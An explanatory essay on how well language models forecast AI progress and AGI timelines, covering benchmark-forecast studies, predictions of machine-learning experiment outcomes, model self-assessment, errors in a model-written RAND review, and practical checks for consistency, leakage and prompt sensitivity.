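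The six forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam without tools imply that progress will slow sharply. Another CUSP question dates a score of 21.6% to June 2025, so the record had risen by 35 points in ten months. Continuing that rise in a straight line gives 78% for October 2026, and assuming instead that the odds of a correct answer keep growing at the same percentage rate gives 77%. The models' forecasts range from 59% to 68%, or between one tenth and one half of the earlier pace. A slowdown might be justified, since faulty questions can limit the highest achievable score, but human forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores in the same way. If the October record is above 68%, all six forecasts will have been too low.

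Some of the forecasts are also impossible, because a record can't fall. DeepSeek R1 predicted a record of 64% in April 2027 and 62% in October 2027, and GPT-OSS made the same kind of mistake for the exam with tools. Both models evidently produced the forecast for each date without checking it against the others.

Wu and colleagues report one Time Capsule result. In April 2026, the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. The odds method does slightly better here too. It gives June, if the 72.6% that AI had reached on OSWorld at the end of 2025 is comparable. But this single result is weak evidence of a general bias, because the question resolved a month after it was asked, which left almost no room for a forecast to be too early.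 The forecasts for fixed dates are a better test because they can be wrong in either direction.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

A more direct test is whether a model can predict if a change to an AI system will help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used eight old competitions from the website Kaggle, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares and recognizing dog breeds. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five current models predicted the new score from the program, its original score and the exact code change. The analysis covers 269 of the changes, because the rest failed to run or got no usable prediction.

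Scores on different tasks aren't comparable, so Bansal and colleagues measured each change in standard deviations (σ) of the real changes on the same task. They plotted predicted change against actual change and fitted a straight line. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| Model | R² | Slope of the line | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
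| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Bansal and colleagues estimate that a researcher who ran only the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea. But the model's accuracy varied by task, with an R² of 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. In one of the dog experiments, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a model simple, and predicted that this would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a drop, of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ.

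Some of the success may come from memorization, since people have been publishing their solutions to Kaggle competitions for years. The experiments were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Because each ran only once, its result depends partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster would have an R² below 1.

### Do models underestimate large changes?

In the plot, all five models underestimate the size of large changes, as Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes, which are all below 1. When the score improved by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. This doesn't mean that the predictions were too cautious.

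Suppose the effect of an idea is the sum of two coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and a forecaster can see only the first coin. The best prediction is the value of that coin. When the total is +2, the forecaster has predicted +1 and seems to have underestimated the effect by half. But whenever the forecaster predicts +1, the total is +2 or 0, which averages +1, so the predictions are the right size. They fall short of the largest results because those results are partly due to luck, which a good forecast doesn't include.

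In this example both the slope and R² are 0.5, and they match for any calibrated forecaster. With "cov" for the covariance of predicted and actual changes, and "var" for a variance,

slope = cov / var(actual)

R² = cov² / (var(actual) × var(predicted))

If predictions are right on average, their covariance with the actual values equals var(predicted), so the slope and R² both equal var(predicted) / var(actual). A calibrated model with an R² of 0.49 would therefore have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61, so its predictions were slightly too extreme.

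Bansal and colleagues report R² and the slope for each model. Dividing R² by that slope gives the slope of the reverse line, which they don't report. This is the average actual change for each 1σ that a model predicts. It is 0.80 for Opus 5.5, 0.72 for Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3, 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.62 for Kimi K3. All five models overstated the effects of the ideas they judged. If the 269 ideas were independent, the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 would run from about 0.7 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the ideas build on the same program.

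Users of these predictions should therefore shrink them, although the published conclusion suggests enlarging them. The forecasts in CUSP appear late because of a similar mistake. Both comparisons start from the outcome and work back to the forecast, so they penalize forecasters for outcomes that were unusually large or early.

### Learning from earlier results

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested something closer to the work of an AI company. They collected 2,653 experiments on language models, which used about 172,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Most were on training, and some were on making a finished model run faster. They had Claude Opus 5 predict how much each change would help, then compared its ranking of the changes with the true ranking using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

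Opus 5 averaged a correlation of 0.51 across five sets of experiments when it relied on general knowledge alone, and 0.77 when the prompt included records of earlier experiments from the same set. The records mattered more than the choice of model. On one of the sets, all 13 models tested did better with records (0.64 to 0.90) than any model did without them (−0.36 to 0.62). Having a model reason for longer helped much less, raising the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65.

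Records from other sets of experiments helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 on five sets about training small language models. They can also mislead. In one test, experiments on other systems suggested that a variant of a training method called Muon would help, so a simple statistical rule that copied the most similar past results predicted an improvement. But the system being tested already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records, apparently because it took the existing setup into account.

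Past results also improved predictions in a study by Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave language models pairs of ideas from AI papers and asked which idea had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. After further training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Training it on its own written reasoning about the pairs didn't help.

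Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which is slightly unfair. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule.

The paper also reports that the trained system beat human experts by 64.4% to 48.9%, but on only 45 pairs, all about language processing. The system got 29 right, and the majority vote of five experts got 22. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact gives 27. The system was probably better than a typical group of experts, but a lead of two pairs is too small to show that it was better than the best ones. On 35 unpublished ideas, which couldn't have been in its training text, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

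Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) applied the same method to much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, they built a set of 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards to train these models.

These results are a reason to distrust a chatbot's unaided opinion about which research direction will lead to AGI. The models that predicted research well had seen the outcomes of hundreds or thousands of similar attempts. The closest records for AGI come from weaker systems built on smaller budgets, so relying on them could go wrong the same way it did with the Muon records.

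### Do models know what they can do?

The evidence doesn't suggest that language models have inside knowledge of AI, even of their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at a task, then had them attempt it. Every model was overconfident. Most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would pass from the ones they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

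Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps. By contrast, a person who has struggled with the first half of a job usually becomes less sure of finishing it. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, so the bad decisions came from errors in those estimates.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether models could predict things about their own answers, such as whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to respond. Models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones weren't consistently better.

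Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. The Kaggle experiments provide some newer evidence, because the models that proposed the changes knew which way the score was supposed to move. When asked for an improvement, Fable 5.1 produced one 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. None of the three was noticeably more optimistic about its own ideas than about the other models' ideas.

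A reader can't correct for all these errors with one adjustment. Models were too confident about their own success and overstated the effects of changes to a program, but their forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam look too cautious. If a model predicts AGI in 2034, a reader can't tell from its record on these tests whether that date is more likely to be too early or too late.

### From one step to many

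AGI by 2035 would be the result of thousands of experiments, but these studies test predictions about single experiments. Over a long series, errors in single predictions may cancel out or add up. Suppose a model predicts that effective compute will grow tenfold every year, or nine tenfold steps between the end of 2026 and the end of 2035. If each year's growth misses the prediction by about 20% of a step, at random above or below, the errors mostly cancel, and the ninth step comes within about seven months of the predicted date. If every year brings only 0.8 of a step, the ninth comes in early 2038. The 0.8 is taken from Opus 5.5's results on Kaggle and is only an illustration. Bansal and colleagues suggest testing sequences of ideas in future work.

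The tests also give the model information that a forecaster of AGI lacks. In CUSP's multiple-choice questions, the approach that worked is always one of the four options, and in the Kaggle tests the model sees the finished code. Nobody can give a model a list of routes to AGI and guarantee that one of them is right. CUSP's open-ended questions are more like forecasting AGI, and GPT-5.4's proposals on those questions seldom resembled what had worked.

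Like tournament questions, these forecasts cover short periods. The Time Capsule's forecasts of benchmark scores run for at most 18 months, during which investment and regulation can stay much the same. A model forecasting nine years ahead would have to predict both.

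## How should a model-written forecast or review be used and checked?

Language models now write reviews of AGI forecasting as well as individual forecasts. One example is the 2026 report by Sarma and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the prose. The researchers describe how they checked it, so readers can see what kinds of error get past careful human checking.

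Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher gave the models structured outlines, and the models wrote drafts from what they had learned in training. The team then checked facts and citations, added newer publications and sent problems back to the models for revision, dozens of times. At the end, each coauthor separately checked every reference, partly with a model's help.

The models sometimes cited papers that didn't exist, gave wrong publication years or attributed quotations to the wrong source. They also included outdated information, confused distinct concepts and made sources sound more confident than they were. Sarma and colleagues saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in a particular direction. However, they don't say how many errors they found or how they judged the direction, so this is only an impression. A model can also bias a review by leaving out inconvenient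 studies, even if it makes no factual errors.

### What a citation check misses

In their summary, Sarma and colleagues call AI Impacts' 2023 survey the most recent large expert survey as of early 2026. They describe its median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a 13-year shift from a survey "conducted just one year earlier". Both statements are defensible, since AI Impacts hadn't yet released the results of its December 2024 survey. Together, though, they give the impression that researchers had brought their forecasts forward by 13 years just before the report came out. The citation strengthens that impression by giving the date as 2025, the year a journal published the survey.

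The shift actually happened between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues use nearly the same phrase, "only one year earlier", in the abstract of their January 2024 preprint, where its meaning is clear. A later chapter of the RAND report gives both survey years correctly, so comparing the two passages would have exposed the problem.

The same summary makes a plainer mistake when it says full automation of labor requires economic deployment. Deployment isn't part of the survey's definition, and the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The mistake seems to explain why the survey's dates for HLMI and full automation are about 70 years apart, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way.

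Sarma and colleagues also repeat Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' AI forecasts were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. The quotation is accurate, but the comparison was based on the spreadsheet mistake that Grace found in 2016. The original paper still contains the mistake, so anyone checking the quotation against it also has to search for later corrections.

We can't tell whether a model or a person introduced these errors. They don't undermine the report's main conclusion that AGI forecasting is immature. No AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so we can't judge their calibration. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, and influential models usually come from a single team. Sarma and colleagues say that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce those models or checked them for coding errors. The blogger titotal's critique of *AI 2027*, which led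 to corrections, shows what such work can find.

The report rates specific AGI dates as a weak signal and the general movement toward earlier dates as a strong one. The second rating seems generous because it relies on agreement among "independent" methods, but forecasters read each other's work and several use the same METR data. The report itself warns that people in forecasting and at AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated.

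### Recent pages with old news

A model that searches the web can avoid outdated training text but still pick up an outdated forecast. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on 12 October 2026, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The article dates the change to January but presents it as news, and doesn't mention that he shortened his forecast in April.

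The 2034 date wasn't his AGI median in January either. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median at that time as December 2030. When *AI 2027* came out, his median was 2028, and its authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year. His median therefore moved later by between two and three years, not seven.

Voss's headline gives 2034 as the date for AGI, but the article gives it as the date for superintelligence and puts autonomous coding in the early 2030s. The coding date matches Eli Lifland's January median for the Automated Coder, which was early 2032, rather than his colleague Kokotajlo's, which was late 2029. Both of Voss's dates probably came from the group's forecasting website, which used Lifland's estimates by default. The group complained in January that several newspapers had attributed the result to Kokotajlo.

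In April, AI Futures Project moved its AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's at around mid-2029. A model that found only Voss's article would give a date about five years later than Kokotajlo's updated median, and its source would look current. Limiting the search to recent pages would make this more likely, because the article is six months newer than the April update.

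To avoid this, a reader should note when the forecaster made each forecast, not just when the page appeared, and check the forecaster's own site for later revisions. The January post now opens with a note about the April update.

### Models as judges of progress

AI companies also use models to judge how fast AI is improving. One reason is that outside tests don't measure AI's effect on research inside a company, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. The tests also quickly stop being informative. On CORE-Bench, where an AI has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

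In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasts of a late AGI would need revision if AI automated more than 50% of AI research, so a rating error could have a large effect on those forecasts.

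Suppose Claude leads 100 of 1,000 pieces of work. If the rater recognizes all 100 but also wrongly counts 18% of the other 900, the total is 262, or 26%. The February figure of under 1% is some evidence against so large an error, because a rater that wrongly counted 18% of ordinary work would have reported about 18% even when almost nothing qualified. This argument works only if Anthropic used the same rater and the same kind of work in both months. A newer rater model might count more borderline work, and tasks that Claude almost leads may have become more common.

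The best check would be for people to rate a random sample from each month without seeing the model's ratings. They should use records of who did what, because impressions can be badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Even an accurate index would measure how much work AI does, not how fast research advances. As AI research gets harder, companies may have to automate more of it just to maintain their current pace.

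### Asking the question

The first step in getting a usable forecast from a model is to specify the event and the date. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The question "When will AGI arrive?" leaves the definition to the model, so a better one is "What is the probability that, by 31 December 2035, a company will be selling an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation?"

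The user should record the model's exact version, the full prompt, the date, the stated knowledge cutoff and every page the model opened. Sarma and colleagues doubt that anyone could exactly repeat their procedure, because AI companies replace models so quickly. A record still lets a reader see whether two forecasts differ because of the model, the prompt or the evidence.

A model may know about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues mention reports that the hidden instructions in Anthropic's chat app included information about Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Some developers publish no cutoff. In that case, the cutoff can be no later than the release date, but search and hidden instructions can still add newer information.

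Next, the user should vary the prompt. Asking AI researchers for dates instead of probabilities halved their expected wait for HLMI, so it makes sense to ask a model both ways. The user should also vary any base rate in the prompt, because a model may anchor on it. For example, a user could ask both forms of the question with no base rate, with 1% and with 10%, and repeat each version five times, for 30 answers in total.

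If the answers track the base rate the user supplied, the model is largely repeating the user's own number. If identical prompts produce answers as far apart as different prompts do, much of the variation is random. In either case, the range of answers is more informative than any single answer.

### Do the answers fit together?

A user can also check whether a model's forecasts for different dates are compatible. It's best to ask about each date in a separate conversation. A model that sees all the dates together can easily put its numbers in the right order without having a consistent view. Suppose that it gives these answers, which are invented for illustration:

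| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 | 45% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 | 40% |
| Chance by the end of 2040 if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035 | 30% |

If AGI arrives by 2035, it has also arrived by 2040, so the third answer shouldn't be lower than the second. Anyone who treated these numbers as fair prices would be certain to lose money. A trader could sell them, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035, and buy from them, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it arrives by 2040. The trader would keep the 5-cent difference whatever happened, because if the first ticket pays out, so does the second. If AGI arrived between 2036 and 2040, only the second ticket would pay out, and the trader would gain another dollar.

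The fourth answer helps to find the likely mistake. Together with the 45% for 2035, it implies that the chance by 2040 is

45% + 55% × 30% = 61.5%

Changing the 40% to 61.5% makes all four answers compatible. Keeping both the 40% and the 30% would require a chance *p* by 2035 that satisfies

*p* + (1 − *p*) × 30% = 40%

which gives *p* = 14%. That is lower than the 20% for 2030, so the user would have to change the 2030 answer as well. The 40% is therefore the natural one to doubt, though nothing in the arithmetic proves that the other three are right.

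A single contradiction could be due to chance, so the user should repeat the questions before concluding much from it. Asking the model to correct itself is less useful, because the model can put three numbers in the right order without using any new evidence. DeepSeek R1 made this kind of mistake when it forecast that a benchmark record would be lower in October 2027 than in April 2027.

Other checks also test whether a model's forecasts are consistent. A model that gives AGI a 45% chance by 2035 should give a 55% chance when asked whether it won't arrive by then. HLMI shouldn't be more likely by any date than AI that only has to do the non-physical part of the same work, provided both are defined by feasibility. But a forecast can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. Chances of 1%, 2% and 3% for the three dates are consistent but may be much too low.

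### Testing on past and future questions

A backtest can show whether the same model and prompt would have predicted earlier AI progress, if the answers don't leak to the model. Each question's answer must be possible to confirm by the test date, whichever answer is correct. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a few months between the model's stated cutoff and the first event. If the model can search, they recommend limiting it to a saved collection of documents from the period or a small set of sources with reliable dates.

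Removing whole pages that reveal the outcome can make the test easier than the original forecast. An earlier version of such a page may have contained evidence for the opposite outcome, which a forecaster at the time would have seen.

The list of questions can also be biased if someone writes it after the events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in the year. A forecaster could have asked beforehand about its third-quarter revenue, which turned out to be zero, but few later news articles would prompt that question. In a test about AI progress, the missing questions might concern cancelled models and abandoned projects. A model that always predicted fast progress would then seem more accurate than it is.

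Human forecasts can leak too. People on the platform Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A model tested on that question could have copied their forecasts or reasoning.

New questions avoid most of these problems. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. A user can do something similar by asking the model for forecasts for the end of 2027 on the same day as the AGI forecast. The user can then score them once the results are in, as Epoch AI did with people's forecasts for 2025. The user should also score a simple extension of the current trend, because a model that can't beat it has added little.

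Scoring forecasts repeatedly can reveal a persistent bias. In Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting experiment, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark progress. The most useful questions are ones where people who expect AGI by 2030 disagree with people who expect it after 2040, such as whether an AI can run a shop at a profit. But nobody has worked out how much weight to give a good short-range record in a forecast about 2035.

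### Using a model's number alongside one's own

The user should keep the model's probability separate from the evidence it cites, and note the source and date of each fact. Correct facts are still useful even if the probability moves by 30 points when the wording of the question changes.

Trials of people forecasting with a model's help suggest that discussing a question with a model can be useful even when its advice is poor. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people answer forecasting questions with the help of a chatbot. One version followed the advice given to superforecasters, and another was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both made people 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker chatbot that gave no numerical forecasts. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the gains were 41% with the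 superforecasting version and 29% with the overconfident one.

The 2024 study that pooled twelve models also tested whether human forecasts could improve those of the models. Two of the models received the median human forecast and could revise their own. Their revised forecasts were more accurate, but averaging the original human and machine forecasts worked better still. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced and questions that resolved within months, so they don't show that either method improves an AGI forecast.

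People have a reason to write down their own probability before looking at the model's. Someone who thinks AGI has a 30% chance by 2035 and then sees a model's 50% can average them to get 40%. Someone who sees the 50% first may settle on 45% without noticing its influence, and averaging the two numbers would then count the model's opinion twice.
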